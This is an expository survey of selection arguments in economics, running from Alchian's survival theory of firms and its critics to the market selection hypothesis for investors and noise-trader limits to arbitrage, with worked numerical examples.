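An economist who knows the conditions for survival can predict which kinds of firm will become more common. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving the next day, even though none of the travelers knew where the gasoline was. If the gasoline moves to another road, travelers stranded there can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes even though no one has switched roads.

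In his business example, wages rise. Suppose two firms make the same product with different amounts of labor and machinery, and an hour of machine time costs 10 dollars.

| Firm | Labor hours per unit | Machine hours per unit | Unit cost at a wage of 10 | Unit cost at a wage of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 80 | 110 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 90 | 105 |

If the product sells for 92 dollars before the wage rise and 107 dollars after it, firm A goes from a profit of 12 dollars a unit to a loss of 3 dollars, while firm B still makes 2 dollars. Both managers could truthfully tell Lester that they never adjust their methods to wages. But once firm A closes, the industry's average labor per unit falls to 3 hours, from 4.5 hours if the two firms had produced equal amounts.

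Alchian concluded that questionnaires about how managers decide could not test the theory. Figures on actual employment could still test it. The argument includes no estimate of how long the change will take. If firm A can survive on its savings, a forecast based on the managers' answers could be right for years.

### Luck, imitation and trial and error

Alchian argued that luck could explain why many firms have lasted for generations, using an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. According to Alchian, a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs.

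The chance that a pair is still playing after N tosses is approximately √(2/(πN)). This gives somewhat smaller numbers, about 80 pairs after ten years and 8 after a thousand. By either estimate, a few of the million pairs last a very long time through luck alone. A firm's age is therefore weak evidence of good management unless one also knows how many firms started with it and what risks they took.

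Alchian thought that managers mostly copy whatever seems to have worked for others, rather than acting at random. This would explain conventional markups, standard accounting ratios and accepted ideas about how much to spend on advertising. Copying also protects managers from blame, since people more readily forgive them for failing if they followed the usual rules. Because nobody copies perfectly, some firms innovate by accident, and others then copy them. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection.

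Managers also learn by trial and error, but Alchian doubted that this leads them to the best policy. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock by always moving upward, but it might have to climb down first to reach the top of the mound. A firm that accepts only changes that raise its profit can get stuck in the same way. If demand and costs keep changing, it may not be able to tell whether a higher profit came from its new policy.

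Alchian also qualified his argument by noting that how common a practice becomes depends on the chance that somebody tries it as well as on its chance of survival. If both firms in the wage example used 6 hours of labor per unit, the average would still be 6 after one closed.

Having many firms does not remove this limit. Alchian pointed out that if enough people bet at random on eight horse races, somebody will pick all eight winners. With ten horses in each race, each bettor has a one in 100 million chance of doing so, so we would need about 100 million independent bettors to expect one success. Few industries have more than several thousand firms, and firms that copy each other try fewer different things than their number suggests.

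### Do survivors maximize profit?

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953, arguing that economists can treat firms as if they knew their costs and demand and maximized their expected returns, whatever determines their decisions. One of his reasons was that firms whose behavior happens to fit this description prosper and expand, while others lose resources. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his conclusion that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis" of profit maximization.

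Alchian predicts which way an industry's practices will move, among those that firms have tried, whereas Friedman predicts where the industry will end up. Levallois describes Alchian's conclusion in terms close to Friedman's, saying that the industry comes to consist only of maximizing firms. But Alchian warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" by expecting firms to converge on the best response to a change.

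Stephen Enke, a colleague of Alchian's, had linked the two claims in 1951 by arguing that intense competition eliminates firms that are merely good enough. The firm that spends 16 + q² dollars to make q units, used earlier to illustrate Becker's random producers, shows how this works.

| Price | Outputs that at least break even |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 8 |
| 9 | 2.4 to 6.6 |
| 8.20 | 3.2 to 5 |
| 8 | 4 only |

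At a price of 10, the most profitable output is 5 units, but a firm can survive with an output well away from that. Profits attract new firms, whose output pushes the price down. When the price reaches 8, only firms that produce exactly 4 units, the most profitable output at that price, break even. An economist who assumed that every firm had calculated its most profitable output would then correctly predict what the surviving firms produce, whether or not any firm had done so.

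However, the price falls to 8 dollars only if some firms try an output of 4. If every firm produces 6, each has an average cost of 8.67 dollars, and new firms stop entering once the price falls to that level. Competition then eliminates all profit even though no firm maximizes it. Enke limited his conclusion to active competition and excluded isolated monopolies, which can survive for a long time with poor policies.

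### What selection has to work with

In a 1952 article in the *American Economic Review*, Edith Penrose objected to comparing firms with organisms at all. According to Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she thought that people run firms with intentions, such as making a profit, and that a theory has to include these intentions to explain what firms do. Alchian replied that his theory did not depend on the analogy, which he had added because readers of an early draft thought it would help.

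His answer seems fair for the wage example, since firm A's losses close it whatever its manager intends. Penrose's objection is stronger when applied to which practices firms will try. Managers seeking profit may react to higher wages by looking for ways to save labor, so the new practices would not be a random sample of the possible ones. A forecaster who wants to know which practices will be available for selection therefore cannot ignore the managers.

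Another problem is that selection changes an industry only if successful firms keep doing what made them successful, the equivalent of heredity. Alchian's travelers stay on the roads they first chose. If firms instead picked a new output at random every year, last year's survivors would be no more likely than newcomers to choose well this year, and an economist could not use closures to predict future output. Levallois writes that Penrose, and later Sidney Winter, considered it a serious weakness that Alchian did not say what keeps a firm's behavior stable.

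In their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Winter and Richard Nelson argued that much of what a firm does consists of routines, established ways of setting prices, hiring and investing that continue from year to year. This persistence makes selection possible, but it also makes it harder for a firm to respond when conditions change. Selection also requires enough competition for bad routines to hurt a firm, which a protected market may lack.

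Winter and Nelson also modeled how selection could produce maximizing firms. In their model, firms grow by reinvesting what they earn, prices stay fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. The most profitable firms then grow fastest and eventually dominate the market.

A simple version of this process shows how long it can take. If every firm reinvests all its profit, firm i's share of the industry's capital, sᵢ, changes at the rate

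sᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is its rate of return and r̄ is the average return on the industry's capital. The average return then rises at a rate equal to the variance of returns across that capital. This parallels a theorem about natural selection by the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose work Levallois believes influenced Alchian. The more firms differ, the faster the average improves, and once they are all alike it stops improving, whether or not they are any good.

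Suppose good firms earn 10% a year and mediocre ones 6%. If good firms start with a tenth of the industry's capital, they take 110 years to reach nine tenths. Most industries change a great deal in that time. With returns of 30% and 6%, good firms would take only about 18 years. Selection on fixed routines is therefore more useful for predicting which very costly practices will disappear than for predicting the effects of small differences between reasonable ones.

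### When profits do not lead to survival

Prices change as firms grow. Suppose some bakeries burn oil and others burn gas. If those that burn oil are more profitable and expand, they may drive up the price of oil until those that burn gas do better. The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that anyone who defends profit maximization by appeal to selection should model the selection process. Blume and Easley did this in a 2002 paper in which prices respond as firms grow. They found that only profit maximizers remain if the industry settles into a steady state. They also found that it may never settle, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

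Random losses can bankrupt even a firm that maximizes expected profit. In Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's 1999 model, owners choose how much of a firm's earnings to withdraw as dividends. A firm that maximizes expected profit chooses the dividends with the largest expected value to its owners, who prefer to receive money sooner. Blume and Easley explain that such a firm therefore keeps no more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses will eventually exhaust its reserves.

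Suppose a firm has 3 million dollars in reserve. Each year it gains a million with probability 60% and loses a million with probability 40%, and it closes when its reserves run out. If its owners withdraw everything above 3 million, three bad years in a row always ruin it. The probability of this in any given three years is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so its chance of lasting 99 years is at most 0.936³³, about 11%.

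A firm that never pays a dividend has a (0.4/0.6)³ chance of ever failing, or about 30%, so its chance of lasting 99 years is at least 70%. After a century, most of the survivors would be firms of this kind, even though they are worthless to their owners. A firm could also pay out part of its growth and still have some chance of lasting forever. An economist would be wrong to infer from the survivors that firms maximize the value of their dividends.

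Both arguments assume that firms rely on their own earnings, but firms can also raise money from investors. Blume and Easley note that if investors could insure against every possible event and had correct expectations, they would never finance a firm that did not maximize profit. Such a firm would not produce anything, so selection would not be needed to eliminate it. If some investors have incorrect expectations, badly run firms can survive for as long as those investors have the money to finance them.

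### Beating a rival at a cost

Mark Schaffer pointed out in 1989 that even without uncertainty, the firm most likely to survive may not be the one that maximizes profit. Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price of their product is 12 minus their total output. If both produce 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing its own output while the other stays at 4. The table shows what happens if one firm changes its output.

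| Its output | Price | Its profit | Rival's profit | Its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Producing 6 cuts the firm's own profit by a quarter and its rival's by half. If each firm has to earn 10 to repay a loan, the rival closes and the firm that failed to maximize its profit survives. Alchian's comparison with a race fits this case, because a runner can also win by slowing down the others. Friedman's argument does not fit, because maximizing profit here does not keep the firm ahead.

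If both firms produce 6, the price is zero and neither earns anything. But neither can earn more than the other by producing a different amount. For instance, a firm that cuts its output to 4 earns 8, while its rival earns 12.

*The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Fernando Vega-Redondo, 1997) shows how imitation can lead firms to this result. In the model, firms copy the output of the firm that earned the most, and occasionally try a different output at random. All firms sell at the same price, so in the example the firm with the largest output earns the most as long as the price is above zero. The others copy it, total output rises, and the price falls. With production costs, total output can also rise so far that the price no longer covers the cost of an extra unit. The firm with the smallest output then earns the most, and total output falls as the others copy it.

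In the long run, imitating firms spend almost all their time at the output where price equals marginal cost. This is the competitive equilibrium, which textbooks derive for firms too small to affect the price. It can correctly predict the price even when firms don't maximize profit. In the example, two imitators would bring the price down to the competitive level of zero, while two profit-maximizing firms would keep it at 4.

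The difference matters mainly when there are few firms. If n firms each maximize profit given what the others produce, the price in this example is 12/(n + 1). It falls from 4 with two firms to 0.57 with twenty, which is close to zero. The argument also requires that survival depend on relative profit, or that firms can see what their rivals produce and earn. If each firm needs to earn only 5 to stay in business, both survive when one of them produces 6, and that firm earns 4 less than it would have by maximizing profit.

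### How strongly markets select

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, and they would differ less if market selection were quick and strict. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical narrowly defined manufacturing industry in the United States, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much with the same inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow's *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009) reports average ratios of more than five to one in those two countries. It estimates that manufacturing productivity would be 30 to 50% higher in China and 40 to 60% higher in India if labor and capital were as well distributed among plants as in the United States.

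Some of this variation comes from errors in the data. A correction that Mark Bils, Klenow and Cian Ruane developed in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* (2021) reduced the estimated gains from moving resources to better plants by 20% in India and by 60% in the United States. The remaining gaps are hard to reconcile with the idea that only firms close to the best possible practice survive, but easier to reconcile with Alchian's weaker requirement that a firm be good enough compared with its actual rivals.

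Productive plants do have an advantage, though. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson studied how large it is. Most earlier research had measured a plant's output by its revenue, which makes a plant look productive if it charges high prices. Foster and colleagues chose products such as concrete, sugar and plywood, for which they could also measure physical quantities. Plants that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so measuring output by revenue understated their advantage.

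Plants were more likely to survive if they were efficient or if demand for their product was strong, and demand had the larger effect. A plant with loyal customers or no competitors nearby can stay in business with mediocre methods. This fits Alchian's view that profit decides survival, but it weakens any forecast that the most efficient producers will take over. New plants also charged less than established ones, so studies that measured efficiency by revenue had underestimated how efficient the new plants were.

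The strength of selection can also change over time. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) found that American businesses' hiring had become less responsive to their productivity over recent decades. Productivity differences between firms had grown over the same period, which should have moved more workers between firms if hiring had stayed as responsive. A forecaster who relied on how quickly productive firms displaced unproductive ones in the 1980s would therefore have overestimated selection in later decades.

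These findings also make it risky to assume that a practice is useful just because it survives. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, use Alchian's argument against economists who see biased decisions everywhere in business. They suggest that conservatism and excessive bureaucracy may help profitable firms by limiting individual managers' biases, and they treat the persistence of these traits as strong evidence that they do.

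Bureaucracy may well have this benefit, but its persistence is weak evidence that it does. If all the firms in an industry are equally bureaucratic, none of them loses business to a leaner rival, and a firm with loyal customers could survive some waste even if it had such a rival. Penrose complained in 1952 that biological analogies gave the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and drew attention away from public policy. One could test whether bureaucracy helps by comparing firms in the same market that have more and less of it.

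## Shifts of wealth between accurate and inaccurate investors

An investor who forecasts badly tends to lose money to investors who forecast well, which leaves her with less to bet next time. In 1964 Paul Cootner argued that this makes asset prices more accurate. Traders who consistently forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would influence the price more and move it closer to the true value. Eugene Fama made a similar argument in 1965. Economists now call this idea the market selection hypothesis. It implies that a price can become accurate even if no investor learns, and it extends Alchian's reasoning about firms to investors.

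### Betting in proportion to beliefs

Suppose investors bet every day on whether some event will happen. A "yes" contract pays a dollar if it happens, and a "no" contract pays a dollar if it does not. Each investor spends all her wealth on the two contracts, in proportion to the probabilities she assigns to the two outcomes. Ann, who thinks the event has a 60% chance, spends 60% of her wealth on yes and 40% on no. Bob thinks the chance is 50% and splits his wealth evenly. At any prices, this rule maximizes the expected growth rate of an investor's wealth, given her beliefs. Economists call it Kelly betting, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956.

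If Ann and Bob have 50 dollars each, they spend 30 + 25 = 55 dollars on yes and 45 dollars on no. They bet only with each other, so the winning contracts must pay out 100 dollars whether the outcome is yes or no. This means there are 100 contracts of each kind, and a yes contract costs 55 cents. This price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

If the event happens, Ann's yes contracts pay 30/0.55 = 54.55 dollars and Bob's pay 45.45. In general,

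new share of wealth = old share × belief/price,

where the belief is the probability that the investor gave to the outcome that occurred, and the price is what a contract on that outcome cost.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence, has the same form. Suppose a statistician thinks the event's true probability is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.5, so she forecasts 0.55. When the event happens, she raises her confidence in 0.6 to 0.5 × 0.6/0.55, or 54.5%. Ann's share of wealth always equals the statistician's confidence in Ann's belief, and the price equals the statistician's forecast. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) therefore describes the market as a Bayesian learner, although neither Ann nor Bob changes their mind.

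Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, simulated 100 investors who bet according to Kelly's rule. All started with equal wealth, and each had a fixed belief about the probability of an event, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The price closely followed the share of past bets in which the event had happened. After it had happened in 10 of the first 15, the richest investors were those who put its probability at about two thirds. When investors bet only a fifth as much as Kelly's rule recommends, wealth stayed more evenly spread and the price kept reacting strongly to recent outcomes.

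### How fast wealth moves

To find the speed, it helps to follow the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's, because the price cancels out of it. The ratio is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 when the event happens and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 when it does not. If the true probability is 0.6, the logarithm of the ratio rises on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per bet. This number is the relative entropy of Bob's belief, a measure of how far it is from the truth. For a true probability q and a belief b, relative entropy is

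q ln(q/b) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − b)),

with one such term per outcome if there are more than two. It is zero when the belief is correct and positive otherwise. As Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, show, the log of the wealth ratio between two investors with fixed beliefs moves in the long run at a rate equal to the difference between their relative entropies.

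Suppose Ann starts with 1% of the wealth. The log of the ratio starts at ln(1/99) = −4.60, so she needs 4.60/0.0201 ≈ 230 bets to reach half the wealth. The table shows what happens if the event occurs in exactly 60% of bets.

| Bets | Ann's share of wealth | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.501 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.507 |
| 200 | 36% | 0.536 |
| 300 | 81% | 0.581 |
| 400 | 97% | 0.597 |

The price hardly moves for the first hundred bets and then approaches the truth fairly quickly. Luck can greatly change the timing, since the change in the log of the ratio on a single bet typically differs from its average by about 0.2, ten times the average gain. After 230 bets, there is about a one in six chance that Ann still has less than 5% of the wealth.

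The time also depends on how wrong Bob is. For small errors, relative entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error about quadruples the time.

| Bob's belief | Relative entropy | Bets until Ann has half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.192 | 24 |
| 0.50 | 0.020 | 230 |
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 900 |
| 0.59 | 0.0002 | 22,000 |

Beygelzimer and colleagues proved a limit on the total forecasting loss this delay can cause, which holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary chooses. They score a forecast by its log loss, ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Over any number of bets, the price's total loss exceeds the best investor's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that investor's initial share of wealth. For Ann, the limit is ln 100, or about 4.6. The limit holds because a larger gap would require her share of wealth to exceed 100%.

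### The least wrong investor

If nobody has the correct belief, wealth moves to the investor whose belief has the lowest relative entropy with respect to the true probability, and the price settles at that investor's belief. This can make the price less accurate. Suppose the true probability is still 0.6, Bob believes 0.5, and Carl believes 0.8. With equal wealth, the price starts at 0.65, which is 0.05 from the truth. Bob's belief has the lower relative entropy, so he eventually owns almost everything and the price falls to 0.5, which is twice as far from the truth.

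Blume and Easley distinguish two ways a market can predict, by balancing different beliefs or by selecting among them. In this case, selecting among beliefs undoes the balance between them. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* gives conditions under which the gains from averaging opposite errors last, provided some investors let the market's consensus influence their beliefs.

Two investors can also be equally wrong. If the true probability is 0.5 and one investor believes it is 0.4 while the other believes it is 0.6, an even split of wealth would produce the right price. But the log of their wealth ratio moves up or down by the same amount with equal probability. According to Blume and Easley, each investor's share of wealth comes arbitrarily close to 100% again and again, so the price keeps swinging between 0.4 and 0.6.

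### When accurate investors must win

Few real investors follow Kelly's rule, so economists have asked whether accurate investors win without it. In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that if everyone saves at the same rate, investors who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth with correct beliefs end up with all the wealth. But Sandroni notes in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) that if nobody invests this way, the winners need not be the most accurate investors.

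Sandroni let investors choose how much to save as well as what to buy. In his model, if all investors are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive. In 2006, Blume and Easley extended the result to any economy where total resources stay within fixed limits and markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on or insure against every possible event. Under these conditions, attitudes to risk do not affect who survives.

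Over 10,000 of Ann and Bob's bets, Ann expects the event to happen about 6,000 times and Bob expects about 5,000. Each thinks the other's number is practically impossible. Bob is therefore willing to give up nearly everything he would own if the event happens 6,000 times in exchange for owning more if it happens 5,000 times. In complete markets, Ann can make this trade with him. If she is right, Bob ends up with almost nothing, however cautious he is.

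### Saving more, for good or bad reasons

Patience can make up for bad forecasts. Blume and Easley define an investor's survival index as

ln β − relative entropy of her belief,

where β, between 0 and 1, is how much she values consumption in the next period compared with consumption now. Anyone with less than the highest index eventually loses everything. In the betting example, β is the share of wealth that an investor keeps in the market after each bet. If Ann keeps 95% and Bob keeps 98%, he gains ln(0.98/0.95) = 0.031 per bet from saving and loses only 0.020 from his worse forecast. Bob takes over, and the price goes to 0.5 even though somebody in the market knew the truth.

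If markets are incomplete, mistaken beliefs can lead people to save more. In an example by Blume and Easley, two equally patient people save by buying the only available asset, which doubles their money every period. The accurate buyer knows this, but the optimist expects the asset to triple the money. Under the preferences assumed in the example, the accurate buyer saves a quarter of her wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. Her wealth halves each period, while the optimist's falls by only a quarter. She starts with half of their combined wealth and has 2.5% of it by the tenth period.

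The accurate investor knows that the optimist is wrong but has no way to bet against him. If there were a contract that paid out only if the asset tripled, she could do so by selling it to him. The example also depends on how saving responds to expected returns. Some people save less when they expect a high return because they need to put aside less to reach their goal, and an optimist who did this would lose wealth relative to her.

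The theorems also assume that people can bet their entire future income, so an investor who keeps making mistakes can end up with nothing to consume even though she still earns a salary. Real investors can rarely borrow that much against their wages, so someone who has lost all her savings on bad stocks can start investing again on her next payday.

### Overconfidence and other preferences

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) describes another way mistaken investors can prosper. Its noise traders, investors whose beliefs are not supported by the available information, misjudge how risky assets are. Those who underestimate risk can end up taking more of it than accurate investors with similar attitudes to risk, and so earn higher average returns.

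Suppose stocks return 6 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20 points (a variance of 0.04). Fairly cautious investors put a share x = 0.06/(3v) of their wealth into stocks, where v is the variance they expect, and borrow if x exceeds 100%. Their long-run growth is approximately 0.06x − 0.02x² above the safe rate.

| Variance the investor believes in | Share in stocks | Average extra return | Extra long-run growth |
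|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (correct) | 50% | 3% | 2.5% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 6% | 4% |
| 0.013 | 150% | 9% | 4.5% |
| 0.008 | 250% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 0.0067 | 300% | 18% | 0% |

Moderate overconfidence makes an investor's wealth grow faster because the accurate investor takes less risk than would maximize growth. Greater overconfidence keeps raising the average return but eventually slows growth, because recovering from a large loss takes an even larger percentage gain.

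De Long and colleagues concluded that noise traders could come to own most of the wealth with a probability close to one, but they assumed that these traders do not affect prices. Blume and Easley object that if noise traders owned most of the wealth, prices would reflect their beliefs, and accurate investors could profit from the errors in those prices.

Blume and Easley also reject the argument that noise traders can survive as a group because a few of them will be very lucky. Suppose each noise trader's wealth is multiplied every year by 1.6 or 0.5, with equal probability. Each trader's expected wealth grows by 5% a year, to about 130 times its initial level after a century, but the typical trader then has about one 70,000th of what she started with. If the group is large, the few winners can keep its total wealth high for a long time. But for any fixed number of traders, even the luckiest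 traders' fortunes eventually shrink, and Blume and Easley show that the group's share of wealth goes to zero.

Preferences matter more when the economy keeps growing. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and how strongly they respond depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they consume more. An investor with accurate beliefs may therefore save too little to survive in the market.

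Jaroslav Borovička's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (2020) considers preferences that separate a person's dislike of risk from her reluctance to let consumption vary over time, which the standard model ties together. When the two are separate, accurate and inaccurate investors can both survive, or either can take over. An investor who has lost most of her wealth has little influence on prices, so the returns available look excellent to her. If this leads her to save enough, her wealth recovers. Borovička finds that such coexistence occurs for plausible preferences, which makes the 2006 theorem less useful for forecasting than its generality suggests.

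### Influence without wealth

Investors who have lost nearly all their wealth can still affect prices, contrary to an assumption in Fama and Cootner's argument. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2006), by Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield, shows this with a model in which an irrational trader's share of wealth can shrink toward zero while his effect on prices stays large. The trader bets heavily on outcomes that he wrongly considers likely. He would be rich if they occurred, so his demand affects the price of claims on those outcomes, and through these the price of stocks today.

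Even in the simple betting market, an inaccurate investor with little wealth can change the price of a bet on a rare event by a large percentage. Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 0.1%. Accurate investors own 99% of the wealth, and someone who puts the probability at 5% owns the rest. The price of a contract that pays out in a disaster is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0015, so insurance costs about 50% too much. The error disappears here as the pessimist loses money, but it can persist in the model of Kogan and his coauthors.

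Investors can also survive without influencing prices. Blume and Easley describe work by Scott Condie on investors who are unsure of the probabilities and judge each portfolio by the worst case they consider possible. If total resources are constant, such an investor can hold a riskless portfolio and never trade. She keeps her wealth, but prices are the same as they would be without her.

### Investors who learn

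Most investors revise their beliefs to some extent, which changes who ends up with the wealth. Easley and colleagues measure an investor's regret as the log wealth she would have had with the best fixed split, chosen in hindsight, minus her actual log wealth. The log of the wealth ratio between two investors changes by exactly the difference between their regrets. An investor therefore survives only if her regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount.

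This standard is hard to meet even for a trader whose forecasts converge to the truth. Suppose Dora starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. Her forecasts converge to the true probability of 0.6, but her regret over T bets grows like ½ ln T, while the expected regret of Ann, who was right from the start, stays bounded. After a million bets, the ratio of Dora's wealth to Ann's is on the order of a thousandth of its initial value, and it keeps shrinking.

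An investor who considers only a short list of probabilities learns faster, and survives against Ann if 0.6 is on the list. If the closest value is 0.59, she becomes convinced of it and eventually loses everything to Dora. Easley and colleagues find that tiny random mistakes in applying Bayes' rule can have the same result. Predicting who survives therefore requires a detailed model of how each investor learns, while predicting the price requires less detail, because the price approaches 0.6 in a market with Dora whether or not Ann is there.

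If investors' beliefs never settle, the price may not settle either. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Roger Farmer in which people disagree forever and so keep betting against each other. Those who win bold bets become extremely rich for a while. Their beliefs then have extra weight in the price, which does not reveal the true probability. A comment on this model, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* (2026), shows that average wealth in the model stays constant, so the bets only redistribute wealth.

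### Selection in actual markets

Wealth moves slowly when outcomes are as noisy as stock returns. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points a year and Bob overestimates the average by 2 points. If returns are normally distributed, the relative entropy of his belief is 0.02²/(2 × 0.2²) = 0.005 a year. Even if he and Ann can bet freely on returns, his share of their combined wealth takes about 220 years to fall from half to a quarter. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets: Does It Work?* (2008), Hongjun Yan found that investors with substantially wrong beliefs could take hundreds of years to lose half their share of wealth.

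Wealth shifts this slowly because it follows Bayes' rule and stock returns provide little evidence about which investor is right. After 220 years of typical returns, a statistician who initially found Ann and Bob equally credible would consider Ann only three times as likely as Bob to be right. Selection can therefore do little to correct beliefs about the average return on stocks, though it may work well for bets with frequent and informative outcomes.

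Brad Barber, Yi-Tsung Lee, Yu-Jane Liu and Terrance Odean analyzed trading records from the Taiwan Stock Exchange for 1995 to 1999 in *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (2009). They found that trading reduced individual investors' returns by 3.8 percentage points a year. Only about a third of this loss came from badly chosen or badly timed trades, which move wealth to other investors, and the rest went to commissions and taxes. The study supports the premise that poor traders lose money to better ones, but it does not test whether prices became more accurate as a result. Five years is also too short to tell whether new savings and new investors replaced the losses.

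Prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, come closer to the simple model. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) shows that the error in such a market's price is the average error in traders' beliefs, weighted by the dollars each trader commits. The price can therefore be accurate even if traders do not resemble voters. But those dollars shift toward the better forecasters only after many bets have resolved. With an advantage like Ann's, a trader who starts with 1% of the money would need about eight months to reach half by betting daily, and more than 900 years by betting only on presidential elections.

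## Arbitrage and the risk created by noise traders

Wealth can take centuries to move from bad forecasters to good ones, but informed investors could correct prices much sooner by trading against other people's mistakes. Suppose a share's fundamental value (its expected future payments, discounted for time and risk) is 100 dollars, and enthusiastic amateurs have bid the price up to 110. An informed investor can sell the share short by borrowing it, selling it at 110 and buying it back once the price has fallen. If informed investors do this with enough money, the price stays close to 100, and a forecaster can ignore the amateurs.

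### The efficient market hypothesis

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. The hypothesis has three forms, which differ in what counts as available:

- In the weak form, prices reflect everything that past prices reveal.
- In the semi-strong form, they reflect all public information, such as earnings announcements.
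- In the strong form, they also reflect information that only some people have, such as a company's managers.

In each form, no trading rule that uses only the information in question can be expected to earn more than the normal return for its risk, because traders compete away any extra profit. If a signal shows that a share is worth more than its price, traders who see it buy until the price catches up, as Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains. Fama did not think this required every investor to be informed, or trading to be free of transaction costs. He found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and only limited evidence against the strong form, though he did not expect such an extreme hypothesis to be literally true.

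Any test of the hypothesis also needs a theory of normal returns. If shares in small companies return 3 percentage points a year more than other shares, they may be underpriced, or they may carry a risk that investors want to be paid for. This problem disappears when two assets promise the same payments, which is why such pairs matter so much in the dispute.

In a 1953 essay on exchange rates, Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument that speculators stabilize prices. A speculator who made prices swing more widely would have to buy when they were high and sell when they were low, and so would lose money. Profitable speculators must therefore reduce the swings. Fama argued in 1965 that informed traders do the same in the stock market.

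Friedman's argument has exceptions even when everyone is rational. *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation* (Ljungqvist, 1993) found that it holds if shocks to the money supply are temporary, because speculators then buy a weak currency before it recovers. If shocks to the growth of the money supply persist, speculators buy strong currencies and sell weak ones, which makes exchange rates more volatile. A speculator who is large enough to move the price can also profit from volatility that she creates. *Price Destabilizing Speculation* (Banerjee, Jagannathan and Wang, 2023) models a commodity market in which a speculator with storage space chooses her orders to lower the price while she buys and raise it while she sells.

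### Two assets with the same dividends

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) argued in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* that informed investors may know exactly what an asset is worth and still not bet much on it, because noise traders could push the price even further from that value before it recovers.

The model isolates the risk created by noise traders by removing every other risk. Two assets pay the same fixed dividend r each period, forever. The safe asset always costs 1, because anyone can turn a unit of goods into a unit of the asset and back. The other asset, called unsafe, also has a fundamental value of 1, but it exists in a fixed quantity, so its price depends on demand.

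Investors live for two periods. They buy assets when young, then sell them to the next generation when old and spend the proceeds. A share μ of each generation are noise traders, who overestimate next period's price of the unsafe asset by ρ. This error is the same for all noise traders in a generation but varies across generations, with mean ρ* and standard deviation σ. All investors have the same risk aversion, γ.

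An informed investor's demand for the unsafe asset is

expected extra return/(2γ × variance of next period's price),

where the extra return is the dividend plus the resale price, minus what the same money would have earned in the safe asset. Noise traders use the same formula but add ρ to the expected return. The price at which both groups together want to hold the fixed supply is

p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²).

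The 1 is the fundamental value. The term with ρ − ρ* raises the price when the current generation of noise traders is more optimistic than usual and lowers it when that generation is less optimistic. The term μρ*/r reflects noise traders' average optimism, which raises the price permanently. The last term is the discount that investors demand because they do not know how optimistic the next generation will be when they have to sell.

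As an example, take μ = 0.5, ρ* = 0.4, σ = 0.4, γ = 25 and r = 1. An interest rate of 100% makes the arithmetic simple and would be realistic for a period of about 25 years. Then

p = 1 + 0.25(ρ − 0.4) + 0.20 − 0.50.

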